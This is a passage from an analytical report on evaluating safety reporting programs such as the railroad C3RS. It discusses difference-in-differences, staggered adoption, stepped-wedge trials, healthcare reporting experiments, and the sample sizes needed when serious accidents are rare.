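The check can easily miss a trend large enough to matter. Suppose that before C3RS existed, Site 1's rate had been falling by 14 percent a year relative to the comparison site's. The middle of the "after" period came 4.1 years after the middle of the "before" period. If the trend had continued over that time, the relative rate would have fallen to about 54 percent of its earlier level (0.86^4.1 ≈ 0.54), which would account for the entire 46 percent reduction.

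Splitting the 3.5-year baseline leaves about 100 derailments in each half at Site 1 and 80 at the comparison site, so the standard error is about 0.21. A significance test at the 5 percent level would detect the 14 percent trend only about one time in four. A trend of 7 percent a year would still account for a 26 percent reduction, and the test would detect it about 9 percent of the time. A finding of "no significant difference in prior trends" may therefore reflect a small sample. It is more useful to report the largest difference in trends consistent with the earlier data and check whether the program's effect would remain after allowing for it.

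Ranney and colleagues also looked at the shape of the change. They plotted cumulative derailments against cumulative cars moved, so the slope of the line is the derailment rate. A long decline in the rate bends the line gradually, while a sudden improvement produces a sharp bend. An old trend would not easily explain a sharp bend at the first corrective action. But something else that started at Site 1 at about the same time could also have caused it, and checking earlier years can't rule that out.

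### The two sites without a comparison

The evaluators' case for C3RS also relies on Sites 2 and 3, for which no comparison data were available.

The main safety concern at Site 2 was derailments caused by switches that an earlier train had run through and damaged. Ranney and colleagues classed a month as "high use" if employees sent C3RS at least one report of a run-through switch. The low-use months were those in the 3.9 years before C3RS began and seven scattered months afterward. Derailments caused by run-through switches averaged 0.80 a month in low-use months and 0.56 in high-use months, which is 30 percent lower.

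These averages correspond to only about 43 and 25 derailments, and the confidence interval for their ratio is 0.43 to 1.15. The evaluators' significant result (p = 0.022) comes from a regression that adjusts for snowfall:

ln(μ) = −0.248 + ln(s) − 0.702u + 0.004su

where s is the month's snowfall in millimetres and u is 1 in high-use months. They read the −0.702 as a reduction of close to 50 percent had the C3RS years not been snowier, since e^(−0.702) is 0.50. But because of the last term, −0.702 is the effect in a month with no snow. In a month with 100 millimetres of snow, the equation gives a reduction of 26 percent, and at about 175 millimetres it gives none. The last term was not significant, so the benefit may not really shrink with snow, but the 50 percent is less solid than it looks.

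Taken literally, the equation also predicts about 78 derailments in a low-use month with 100 millimetres of snow, at a site that averaged less than one. The published units or notation probably contain a mistake, which makes the adjustment hard to check. An FRA presentation (Reilly, 2017) nonetheless lists the larger figure, a "50% reduction" in these derailments, among the results of C3RS.

Injuries to train crews at Site 2 fell by 18 percent, from 9.29 to 7.60 a month. For this analysis, the evaluators defined low use differently, as the time before C3RS plus a 1.3-year period when the site carried out no corrective actions relevant to injuries. Injuries did not improve at Sites 3 and 4, and Site 1 did not supply the data.

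The evaluators acknowledge that Site 2's results were significant only when they compared high use with low use. They say they wanted to know what C3RS could do when people fully used it, which is a reasonable question. But for anyone deciding whether to offer the program, the low-use months belong in the "after" period. If those months had the same averages as the years before C3RS, including them shrinks the reductions to about 26 percent for derailments and 13 percent for injuries.

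They also point out that derailments returned to their old level whenever reporting of run-through switches stopped, and they compare C3RS to an exercise program that works only while people keep it up. But seven months is too little data to make this good evidence. At the old rate, about six derailments would be expected in that time. Even if the true rate had stayed at 0.56 a month, six or more would occur about 20 percent of the time.

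At Site 3, yard derailments from all causes fell by 20 percent, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.030, above the evaluators' preset threshold of 0.025. Site 3 also had another safety program. Ranney and colleagues admit that this limits confidence in the result, but argue that the reductions at Sites 1 and 2 make it more believable. They add that Site 3 submitted fewer reports about derailments, so it got a "lower dose" of C3RS and should have seen a smaller effect.

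The three results share a weakness, which makes this argument less convincing. An industry-wide trend towards fewer derailments would produce a fall in all three, and derailments in the part of Site 4's region without C3RS fell by more than those at Site 2 or Site 3. The analyses also used different starting points: the first corrective action at Sites 1 and 4, the launch of C3RS at Site 3, and the reporting of switches at Site 2. The evaluators' methods even allowed the starting point to be a date after which interviewees said they had seen safety improve, which risks choosing a date to fit the data.

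Of the two sites with a comparison group, one improved relative to it and the other, Site 4, did not. The evaluators attribute Site 4's result to poor implementation, with good reason, since its employees gave little detail in their reports and its unions did not help carry out corrective actions. But the implementation ratings included how valuable people at the site thought C3RS was, so a site where nothing improved would tend to get a worse rating. Even without this overlap, there would be a one-in-four chance that the site with no benefit was also the worst-run of the four by luck.

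### Railroads and factories that volunteer

Difference-in-differences only partly corrects for organisations choosing whether to join. If volunteers have always been safer, their lower rate cancels out because the method compares changes. But if they join because a new chief executive has started to take safety seriously, their rate would have improved anyway, and the estimated effect of the program will include that improvement.

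Environmental regulation has a parallel in the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that monitor themselves and report their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined facilities that committed to doing this under the Clean Air Act. Because volunteers may differ from other facilities to begin with, the study used matching, which compares each volunteer with non-volunteers that looked similar beforehand, for example in size and past violations.

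Matching facilities on past inspections is especially important here, because facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Without this matching, an improvement prompted by an inspection could look like an effect of reporting. Matching can't adjust for things that nobody recorded, such as a plant manager's attitude.

Toffel and Short found that abnormal events causing toxic pollution declined on average at facilities that committed to police themselves. They found strong evidence of this decline at facilities with clean records but none at those with worse records. Regulators also inspected the self-policing facilities less. Inspectors find fewer violations when they visit less often, so this would distort any study that counted the violations they found. Pollution events do not depend on inspections in the same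 way. The journal version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), reports that facilities that volunteered improved their compliance and environmental performance.

Their result is more favourable than most. A meta-analysis they cite found that participants in voluntary environmental programs improved no more than non-participants. The Audit Policy may differ because admitting a violation hurts a company, and one that only wants good publicity can find an easier way to get it.

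The split by past record matters for any plan to extend a voluntary program. Even a perfect comparison of volunteers with similar non-volunteers estimates the effect only for organisations like the volunteers. If reporting mainly helps organisations that already take safety seriously, making it compulsory for the rest could achieve much less. The evidence on C3RS is limited in the same way, since hardly any of it comes from the large freight railroads that have declined to join.

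To avoid bias from organisations choosing whether to join, an evaluation can compare all those invited, including those that declined, with similar organisations that were not invited. Suppose 30 percent of invited railroads join, and accidents fall by 6 percent across the invited group relative to the others. If the invitation itself had no effect and the railroads have equal numbers of accidents, the program cut accidents by 20 percent at those that joined. This method works only if the regulator did not choose which railroads to invite based on how fast they were improving.

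The national figures for C3RS have none of these protections. The FRA analysis that CBS News reported does compare changes, but Multer and colleagues warned that the participants' advantage was inconsistent over time and could have come from other safety measures.

The group of participants also kept changing as some railroads joined and others withdrew. Suppose the group starts with one railroad that has 4 accidents per million train miles, and a second railroad with the same mileage and a rate of 2 then joins. The group's rate falls from 4 to 3, or by 25 percent, although neither railroad has become safer. An evaluator can avoid this by following the same railroads throughout.

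The pandemic also makes parallel trends doubtful. Multer and colleagues found that the pandemic significantly reduced operations at every participating railroad. Many participants carry passengers, while the non-participants included all the largest freight railroads, so there is little reason to think the two groups' accident rates would have moved together through 2020 and 2021.

### When the lessons spread

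A comparison group can also benefit from the program, so the program appears less effective when participants share more of what they learn. Suppose a program cuts accidents by 20 percent at participating railroads, and its lessons cut them by 5 percent elsewhere. The ratio of ratios is 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84, so the estimated reduction is only 16 percent.

Lessons from C3RS can reach railroads outside the program in several ways. NASA publishes a quarterly newsletter and a searchable database of anonymous reports, both of which those railroads can read. One railroad used C3RS reports to develop training in which employees act out real close calls, and Multer and colleagues note that other railroads then adopted it with the FRA's help. Still, spillover between railroads has probably been modest. GAO found that participants could share success stories with each other but that the wider industry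 did not hear them.

Spillover within a railroad is more likely. Site 1 and its comparison site had the same senior manager, who could easily have taken a good idea from one to the other. If that happened, the 46 percent is an underestimate. Sites that share the most outside influences also tend to share the most ideas, so an evaluator might use one comparison site nearby and another far away. If the program looks less effective when compared with the nearby site, spillover may be the reason.

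Spillover can't easily explain why the comparison area at Site 4 improved more than the C3RS area. The comparison area had about 18 times as many derailments, and the C3RS area carried out few corrective actions.

A program can also harm the comparison group, for example if a railroad moves its best supervisors to the pilot site. The comparison would then exaggerate the program's benefit.

### When sites join at different dates

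Railroads joined C3RS over more than a decade. The usual way to analyse such data is a regression that estimates a single effect for the program, while allowing each railroad its own average level and each year its own effect on all railroads. This estimate can be badly wrong if the program's effect grows over time, although economists long treated the method as a natural extension of difference-in-differences.

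Here are two invented railroads whose accident rates would have stayed at 10 without the program:

| Accidents per million train miles | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railroad A, joins at the start of year 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Railroad B, joins at the start of year 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The program reduces accidents in every year that a railroad takes part, by 10 percent in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Comparing A with B from year 1 to year 2 gives the right answer, 0.9.

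From year 2 to year 3, the regression compares B with A, which is already in the program. B's rate falls to 0.90 of its earlier level, while A's falls to 0.78 because its program is getting better. Dividing 0.90 by 0.78 gives 1.16, so joining seems to have raised B's accident rate by 16 percent. The regression, fitted to the logarithms of the rates, averages the two comparisons, giving an estimated 2 percent increase in accidents from the program.

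In *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (2021), Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the regression's estimate is always a weighted average of comparisons like these. Some of these comparisons use railroads that have already joined as the comparison group, so any growth in those railroads' benefit is subtracted from the estimate. Reporting programs are likely to have this problem because trust builds slowly and corrective actions accumulate. The problem does not arise if the effect is immediate and constant.

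*Difference-in-Differences with multiple time periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2021) offers one solution. For each group of railroads that joined on the same date, the evaluator estimates a separate effect in each later year, using only railroads that have not yet joined as the comparison. The evaluator then averages these effects using explicitly stated weights, such as the number of train miles. In the example, this gives a reduction of 10 percent for A in year 2. It gives no estimate for year 3, because every railroad has joined by then. This is less satisfying than a single number from a regression, but estimating an effect for year 3 would require further assumptions.

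### Building a comparison from several sites

Sometimes no single site resembles the one with the program, but a mixture of sites does. The synthetic control method chooses weights for the comparison sites so that their weighted average follows the program site as closely as possible before the program starts. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In this invented example, equal weights on two yards match the program yard exactly:

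| Derailments per 100,000 cars moved | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program yard | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Yard X | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Yard Y | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Half X, half Y | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

The estimated reduction is 26 percent, from 4.7 to 3.5. Choosing the weights from the earlier data, before looking at what happened afterwards, also makes it harder to pick a comparison that makes the program look good.

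Three years are far too few in practice. With enough yards to choose from, some mixture of them will match three noisy numbers by coincidence, and the match won't last. A long period of close agreement is much more convincing, because a mixture that has matched the program yard through several winters and a recession is probably affected by the same things.

The method would not have worked for Site 1 with the comparison site that the evaluators kept, because that site's derailment rate was 2.15 and Site 1's was 4.85, and a weighted average can't be higher than its highest member. The evaluators would have needed data from yards with rates at least as high as Site 1's. They could instead have matched each yard's percentage changes rather than its level, but they would again have had to assume that the changes would have been parallel.

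### How many sites are enough?

The confidence interval for Site 1, from 0.40 to 0.73, is based on about 700 derailments. It accounts for chance in the counts, but it assumes that, without the program, Site 1 would have changed exactly as the comparison site did. Derailments can also change differently at two yards for other reasons, such as a new yardmaster or a different mix of freight, and the comparison included only two yards.

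If each yard's underlying rate typically drifts by about 20 percent over several years, independently of the others, the difference in drift between two yards has a standard deviation of about 0.28 on the logarithmic scale. Combined with the 0.15 from the counts, that gives about 0.32. The confidence interval widens to between 0.29 and 1.02, which just includes 1, or no effect. Counting more derailments at the same two yards would barely narrow it.

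The 20 percent is a guess, but a railroad with many yards could replace it with a measurement. The evaluator calculates the same before-and-after ratio for every yard without the program and sees where the pilot yard ranks. If C3RS had no effect and the pilot yard was no more likely than any other to improve, the pilot yard would have the largest improvement among 20 yards 5 percent of the time. With only one comparison yard, it would have the larger improvement half the time. An evaluator with one pilot yard therefore needs at least 19 comparison yards to reach a p-value of 0.05 by this method, however many derailments each yard has.

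## Can a program be introduced in stages or at random?

Railroads chose whether to join C3RS and where to run their pilots, and whatever guided those choices may also have affected their accident rates. Choosing sites by lottery removes this problem if there are enough of them, because the chosen sites then differ from the rest only by chance, even in unrecorded factors such as a manager's attitude as well as recorded ones such as traffic.

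A lottery can decide when each site starts the program, so every site can still get it. An organisation with thirty sites can rarely train them all in the same month, so some will have to start later anyway. Evaluators call this a stepped-wedge trial, because the sites with the program form a wedge on a chart of sites and dates. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* describes it as a pragmatic way to evaluate a program within the constraints that policy makers and managers face.

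### Three yards in random order

Here three invented rail yards start a reporting program one after another. A 1 means that the yard has the program in that period.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yard A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yard B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yard C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The standard model for such a trial comes from Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*:

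μij = μ + αi + βj + θXij

- μij is the expected outcome at site i in period j.
- μ is the average level without the program in the last period, which serves as the reference.
- αi is the site effect, or how far site i usually lies above or below the average. The model treats these as random draws from a normal distribution.
- βj is the period effect, which raises or lowers the outcome at every site in period j.
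- Xij is the 0 or 1 in the grid.
- θ is the effect of the program.

For counts such as derailments, the same terms can go into a Poisson regression with exposure, and e^θ is then a ratio of rates.

The direct evidence about the program's effect, θ, comes from periods 2 and 3. Only yard A has the program in period 2, and only yard C lacks it in period 3. If A had one more incident than the others in period 1 and has one fewer in period 2, the estimated effect is a reduction of two incidents. No yard has the program in period 1 and all three have it in period 4, but those periods still help show how much the yards usually differ.

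The period effects are essential. Suppose the program does nothing, and every yard has 10 incidents in period 1, 9 in period 2, 8 in period 3 and 7 in period 4 because the track is improving. Yard A starts the program in period 2, yard B in period 3 and yard C in period 4. Average incidents per period fall from 10 before the program to 8 with it at yard A, from 9.5 to 7.5 at yard B, and from 9 to 7 at yard C, so the program seems to prevent two incidents per period at each yard. Randomising the order does not prevent this error, because every yard still has the program only in the later periods. A model with period effects correctly estimates no effect, because it compares yards within the same period. In period 2, for example, all three yards have 9 incidents, although only yard A has the program.

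Hussey and Hughes show that this bias does not depend on how well the program works, and that the schedule alone determines how much each period contributes to it. An evaluator can therefore calculate before the trial how much a given trend would bias an analysis that omits period effects.

The model also assumes that a site gets the full benefit as soon as it starts. Suppose instead that the program cuts incidents from 10 to 8, but only from the second period after a yard joins, and nothing else changes. If we fit the model with a fixed level for each yard, θ comes out at +0.4, so a program that prevents a fifth of incidents appears to cause some. As in the earlier regression on railroads that joined at different dates, the growing benefit at yards already in the program makes the program look worse. Having yards join in random order does not fix this.

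If the evaluator knows the lag in advance, X can be a fraction, such as 0.5 in a site's first period with the program, 0.8 in its second and 1 after that. Hussey and Hughes calculated that a delay of this size considerably reduces a trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect), and that extra measurements at the end restore only part of that power. They advise making each period long enough for the full effect to appear. At C3RS Site 1, corrective actions did not begin until six months after the launch, so year-long periods would make more sense than monthly or quarterly ones. A trial with five yards starting a year apart would then take six years, including a baseline year.

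Another assumption is that the yards would have followed parallel trends without the program, which fails if a hard winter hits only the northern yards. If the yards start in random order, such winters don't favour the program on average, but in a trial with three yards one could easily coincide with a start date. Hussey and Hughes suggest grouping sites whose trends are likely to be similar and giving each group its own period effects.

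### Matching Michigan

Matching Michigan, which ran in English intensive care units from April 2009 to March 2011, was introduced in stages but without random assignment. It aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, tubes that staff insert into a large vein. These infections had reportedly fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter days in an earlier program in Michigan. The English version combined specific practices, such as better skin antiseptic and full sterile drapes, with a standard national system for reporting the infections and efforts to change safety culture.

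Of England's 223 intensive care units, 215 sent in data. The organisers put the units into four groups: the north-east first, then the south and the north a few weeks apart, and finally the units that could not join earlier. Staff in each group had two training days, the first on defining and counting infections and the second, some months later, on preventing them. Separating the training days was a good idea because each group could count infections under the new definitions before it began the rest of the program.

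Infections in adult units fell by 60 percent, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter days in the first quarter to 1.48 in the last. But the first-quarter rate covers only the 15 adult units in the north-east, while the last-quarter rate covers the whole country.

Infections were also falling in units that were still waiting to join. Each new group joined with an infection rate close to the rate the previous group had reached after its training, and the decline did not speed up after the second training day. Units that sent staff to both training days did not have significantly lower infection rates than the others (p = 0.77). Infections caught before patients reached intensive care, which the program did not target, fell along with the rest.

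A before-and-after study would have attributed the whole fall in infections to the program. The improvement in the waiting units suggests that much of the fall was a trend across English hospitals, but it does not prove that the program did nothing. Waiting units could have used the program's materials, which were on a public website from the start, and their staff may have tried harder to avoid comparing badly with units that started earlier. If so, the program caused part of their improvement, and subtracting all of it would understate the program's benefit. Infections from outside intensive care also fell, which points more towards a general trend because staff waiting for training had no control over those catheters. But a national campaign could have influenced other wards too.

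The units also reported their own infections, which is a further difficulty. Outside reviewers checked 177 patients with positive blood cultures at 17 units and agreed with the unit's verdict 94 percent of the time, but mostly on patients whom both judged to have no catheter infection. Of the 21 patients the reviewers judged to have one, the units had reported only 14, missing a third. Testing rates also ranged from 4.8 to 39.6 blood cultures per 100 patient days, and a unit that rarely tests will find few infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that, after this experience, a multidisciplinary collaboration formed in 2011 to create a standardised national surveillance system, whose first six years of results run from April 2017 to March 2023.

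### Experiments on reporting itself

Hardly anyone has run an experiment to find out whether incident reporting reduces harm. In 2012, reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, looked for studies of ways to increase reporting in healthcare. *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* lists only four that met their criteria: one before-and-after study with a control group and three time series. None assigned sites at random. Two found a statistically significant increase in reports. The reviewers asked only whether staff reported more, so even excellent trials in the review would not have settled whether reporting reduces harm to patients.

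Most of the randomised trials have measured incident reporting or views of safety rather than harm. In the Netherlands, researchers randomly divided 30 general practices into three groups. One completed a questionnaire on safety culture, one completed it and held a workshop, and one did neither. The main outcome was the number of incidents the practices reported, which the researchers treated as a proxy for safety culture. *Effectiveness of an educational intervention to improve the safety culture* reports a trial in Galicia, Spain, where researchers randomly assigned pairs of tutors and trainee doctors to a program of training, incident recording and feedback. They measured the number of events reported and the safety grade that doctors gave their practices. In *Safety in primary care (SAP-C)*, a small feasibility study of 11 practices in Ireland and Northern Ireland, doctors used a trigger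 tool to search patient records for unnoticed harm. But these searches were part of the intervention and were not done in the control practices, so they can't show whether the two groups differed in harm.

Chaneliere, Buchet-Poyau and colleagues (2024), in *A multifaceted risk management program to improve the reporting rate*, gave a reporting system to 35 French primary care facilities, then randomly chose 17 to also receive online training, a risk management adviser and meetings to analyse incidents. Over the next 15 months, the reporting rate fell to about a fifth of its earlier level in the control facilities and to about half in those given the extra help. The ratio between the two changes was 2.7 (confidence interval 0.84 to 11.0). The extra help may have slowed the decline, but it did not raise reporting above its starting level.

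The researchers suspect that losing the draw discouraged some of the control facilities. If so, part of the 2.7 ratio reflects their disappointment rather than the benefit of training. Six of the 17 facilities that won the draw never held a meeting. Leaving those six out raised the ratio to 4.35 and made it statistically significant, but this comparison is no longer random because the facilities chose whether to hold meetings.

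The trial that comes closest to testing whether reporting reduces harm used reports from patients. Lawton, O'Hara and colleagues (2017), in *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?*, randomly assigned 33 wards in five British hospitals. Patients on every ward answered questions about safety and described any incidents they had seen. Staff on 17 wards received this feedback twice during the year and met to plan improvements, while staff on the other 16 received theirs only after the trial. The researchers measured harm with a survey that hospitals already had to carry out on one day each month, which counted patients with pressure ulcers, blood clots, falls or urinary infections from catheters.

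After a year, the share of patients free of these harms was almost the same in both groups (a difference of 0.03 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 3.6 points either way). Many of the harms had happened before the patient reached the ward, so the researchers also counted new harms alone, an outcome they added during the trial. The share of patients without a new harm was 1.6 points higher on the wards with feedback (confidence interval −0.6 to 3.8). Only about 4.2 percent of patients on the control wards had a new harm, so this result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 90 percent to an increase of about 15 percent, and the trial can't establish whether the feedback worked.

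Only four of the 17 wards carried out at least three quarters of the program. Lawton and colleagues estimated its effect on wards like those four at 5.4 points (−3.9 to 14.6). Such estimates are roughly the overall difference divided by the share of sites that complied, on the assumption that the other sites got no benefit. This estimate is larger than the share of control patients who had new harms, so it is hard to take literally. The other 13 wards may have benefited a little, or the overall difference of 1.6 points may have been due to chance, and the division would have magnified it.

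*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds on a Los Angeles hospital's existing reporting system. Nurses on each unit help choose one kind of medication error to concentrate on, learn to write more informative reports about it, and hear what the investigators found and what the unit will do. In a newer trial, still under way in June 2025, the hospital randomly assigned 20 nursing units to this program or to their usual reporting. *Conducting a Cluster RCT on Medication Safety in Nursing Units* (Nuckols, Seferian and colleagues, 2021) lists the rate of medication events among the trial's outcomes, separately from the rate of reporting. The trial could answer the question about harm if the researchers detect these events without relying on nurses' reports.

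### Leaks, impatience and too few sites

All 20 units in that trial are in the same hospital, and its medication safety team reviews incidents from every unit. A fix prompted by one unit's reports could therefore reach the control units too. Randomising whole hospitals would reduce this contamination, but there are far fewer hospitals than units to randomise.

Some sites start before their turn, and others aren't ready when it comes. If the keen sites go first, comparing early and late starters means comparing keen sites with reluctant ones. The usual remedy is to analyse each site by its randomly assigned start date, regardless of when or whether it started. This keeps the comparison random, but it estimates the effect of offering the program rather than using it. Lawton and colleagues kept all 33 of their wards to the end, perhaps partly because they planned to give the control wards their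 patients' feedback afterwards. Chaneliere and colleagues wanted 50 facilities but recruited only 36, and they excluded one of those before randomisation.

Even two dozen sites may be too few. Hussey and Hughes examined a planned trial in which 24 county health districts in Washington state would change how they treated the partners of patients with sexually transmitted infections, six districts at a time. With 100 tests per district in each of five periods, or 12,000 in all, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in chlamydia only if the fall was at least 36 percent. In simulations with no real effect, one popular method of analysis gave false positives 8.4 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent, because its formulas are reliable only with a large number of sites. A correction brought this down to about 5 percent.

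A permutation test does not require many organisations. The evaluator estimates the effect using the real start dates, then reassigns the dates among the organisations and repeats the estimate for every other order the lottery could have produced. If the program made no difference, the outcomes would have been the same in any order, so the estimate from the real order should not stand out. The p-value is the share of these orders, including the real one, that give an estimate at least as favourable as the real order's.

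Five organisations that start one at a time can do so in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120. If two start first and the other three start together later, there are only 10 ways to choose the first two, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.10 even if the program ends all accidents.

| Organisations | Schedule | Possible orders | Smallest p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
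| 3 | One at a time | 6 | 0.17 |
| 5 | Two, then three | 10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | One at a time | 120 | 0.008 |
| 6 | Three pairs | 90 | 0.011 |
| 8 | Four, then four | 70 | 0.014 |

With five organisations, staggering the start dates matters more than almost anything else the evaluator can do, but it doesn't make a statistically significant result likely. For a p-value of 0.05 or less, the actual order has to rank among the top 6 of the 120 possible orders. That will rarely happen if the program's effect is small compared with the organisations' ordinary variation.

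The test is also valid only if the order was drawn at random. If a regulator picks the order and the evaluator treats it as random, the p-value means very little. Organisers may reasonably rule out some orders in advance, such as those in which the largest railroad goes first, but the evaluator must then leave those orders out of the test. With five railroads, that rule leaves 96 of the 120 possible orders.

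### When every site must be able to report

A regulator may require every organisation to start reporting on the same day, or may believe that everyone should have a confidential way to raise a concern. In either case, evaluators can randomise something other than the reporting.

| What the lottery decides | What the trial estimates |
| --- | --- |
| Which sites get visits, reminders or training that encourage reporting | The effect of encouragement and, with further assumptions, of the reporting it produces |
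| Which sites hear what happened to their reports | The effect of feedback where people can already report |
| Which sites are first to get an alert about a hazard found elsewhere | The effect of sharing lessons between sites |
| Which reports get a full investigation instead of a brief review | The effect of the additional analysis |

Encouraging yards to use a program comes closest to testing the effect of reporting itself. Suppose visits from a trainer raise the share of yards that use a program actively from 20 to 50 percent, and derailments across all the visited yards end up 3 percent lower than at the others. By the calculation used earlier for railroads invited to join a program, active use cut derailments by 3/0.30 = 10 percent at the yards that became active users because of the visits. This estimate doesn't cover the yards that would have used the program actively anyway, or the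 half that didn't do so even after a visit. The calculation fails if the trainer also reminds crews to check their switches, since that could prevent derailments without any reports.

Dividing by 0.30 also increases the uncertainty. A margin of error of 4 percentage points on the 3 percent becomes about 13 points on the 10 percent. An experiment that relies on weak encouragement is therefore a poor one, however many yards take part.

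A trial can randomise reports instead of sites when there are too few sites, because five organisations might send in a thousand reports a year. Analysts could fully investigate a random half of the less serious reports, briefly review the rest, and count how often the same problems came back in each half. They would first have to group reports about the same problem and assign each group together, because otherwise a repair that followed one report would also prevent the events described in another. Serious reports should all get a full investigation, so the trial could only show whether the less serious ones are worth fully investigating.

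None of these trials estimates the effect of having a reporting program, because every site being compared has one. Feedback, alerts and extra analysis could each add nothing even if the basic program prevented many accidents. The French trial had this limitation, as does the one in Los Angeles. But an organisation that will run a program regardless may find it more useful to learn which parts are worth paying for.

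### Is it fair to make sites wait?

Crews at a yard still waiting for a reporting program may face a hazard, such as a broken switch, that the program would have revealed and somebody could have fixed. They also go without its protection from discipline, which has value to them even if the number of accidents never changes.

When an organisation can't start everywhere at once, some sites will wait with or without a trial. Choosing the order by lottery changes which sites wait but not how many, and is arguably fairer than favouring the sites whose managers have the most influence. The Matching Michigan evaluation noted that randomising is ethically difficult when best practice is already well established, but its units still joined at different times, and randomising their order would not have made the average unit wait longer.

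If one yard is clearly more dangerous than the others, it should probably get the program first and stay out of the trial, while the rest draw lots. Leaving it out also keeps regression to the mean at that yard from being counted as an effect of the program.

A trial is harder to defend when the organisation could start the program everywhere immediately and delays some sites only to create a comparison. The justification then has to be that nobody knows whether the program works. Few trials of incident reporting have measured harm, so its benefit is less certain than supporters tend to assume. A program also takes time away from other safety work. On the British wards, staff attended meetings and drew up plans for a year with no clear benefit to patients.

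Hussey and Hughes say that a stepped-wedge trial may ease ethical concerns, because every site eventually gets the program and no site loses it. They think the design is particularly useful for interventions that an earlier trial has already shown to work. But strong earlier evidence makes any delay hard to justify. If the evidence is weak, promising the program to everyone is premature, and a trial that gives the control group the program only if it works would make more sense, although fewer organisations would volunteer.

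Waiting sites also need a way to deal with urgent dangers, so they should keep their existing hazard reporting, and the organisers should immediately pass on any serious warning to every site. This will make the program look somewhat less effective, as the public website may have done in Matching Michigan. An evaluator should accept that loss, because it would be indefensible to leave a known hazard unfixed to protect the comparison.

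## What can be measured when serious accidents are rare?

Choosing at random which sites get the program can make the comparison fair, even when there are too few serious accidents to compare. A railroad with one serious accident a year could choose its sites this way and still need longer than anyone's career to detect a program that halves its accident rate.

### How many accidents does a study need?

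Take the simplest case. An evaluator counts accidents over equal amounts of exposure before and after a program starts, and nothing else changes. If the program multiplies the accident rate by r, the probability that any one accident in the combined record happened afterwards is

p = r / (1 + r)

With a useless program, r is 1 and p is one half, so the evaluator is in effect testing whether a coin is fair. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 percent significance level (two-sided), the evaluator needs a total of about

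N = [1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (½ − p)²

accidents. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection.

| Reduction in the rate | Accidents before | Accidents after | Total | Years at one accident a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45 | 23 | 68 | 45 before, 45 after |
| 30% | 147 | 103 | 250 | 147 before, 147 after |
| 20% | 350 | 280 | 630 | 350 before, 350 after |
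| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 | 2,830 | 1,490 before, 1,490 after |

A railroad with one accident a year would need 45 years of data before the program began and 45 years after to detect a halved rate. Even if older records showed that the earlier rate was exactly one a year, the evaluator would still need about 25 years of data after the start.

A short study also exaggerates any effect it does detect. If a program halves a rate of about one accident a year, we'd expect about five accidents in the five years before it started and two or three in the five years after, which is far from a statistically significant difference. A significant result would take something like six accidents before and none after, or ten before and two after. Either would look like a reduction of at least 80 percent, rather than the true 50.

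### The rule of three

Sometimes no accidents happen after a program begins. If accidents averaged one a year before the program and the rate hasn't changed, the chance of going t years without one is e^(−t), which falls to about 5 percent at t = 3. It therefore takes three accident-free years to rule out the old rate at the 95 percent level, or sixty years if the old rate was one accident every twenty years.

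The rule of three puts the upper limit on an event's yearly rate at about 3/n after n years without one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, with n as the number of patients (more than 30). A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a 3 percent risk of it.

The 95 percent level here is one-sided. Under the two-sided threshold in the table above, the wait would be 3.7 years.

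Three years without a serious accident are weaker evidence for a program than they may seem. They would be unlikely at a rate of one accident a year, but at a rate of 0.9 they would still occur almost 7 percent of the time, so the improvement may have been very small. The earlier rate is usually an estimate too. If a site had five accidents in the five years before the program and none in the next three, the chance that all five would fall in the earlier period if the rate had not changed is (5/8)⁵, or about 10 percent.

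The evaluator must also choose the start date of the three years in advance. A site that averages one accident a year has a 37 percent chance of going at least three years without an accident at some point in a ten-year period, and somebody can usually find a safety measure that began shortly before that stretch.

### Pooling sites and using prior information

Pooling data from several railroads is the most practical way to get more accidents to analyze. Forty-five railroads with one accident a year each would record 90 accidents in two years, while a single railroad would need 90 years. But pooling only reduces the effect of chance. If accidents are falling across the industry, a pooled before-and-after comparison will give a precise but wrong estimate of the program's effect, because it will include the industry-wide decline.

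Pooling also estimates an average effect, weighted toward the sites with the most accidents. Suppose a railroad has ten yards, one with nine accidents a year and the others with one each. A program that cuts accidents by a third at the first yard and has no effect at the others will reduce the pooled total by 17 percent, from 18 to 15. That figure is correct for the whole railroad but not for any single yard. If a bad winter causes accidents at many yards, the pooled accidents are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent accidents would.

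Analysts should pool event-free records before applying the rule of three. For ten sites with three accident-free years each, the rule gives an upper limit of one accident a year per site, or ten a year in total if these limits are added. Applied to all 30 site-years together, it gives 0.1 a year per site, or one a year in total. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because its pessimism compounds when analysts combine several probabilities.

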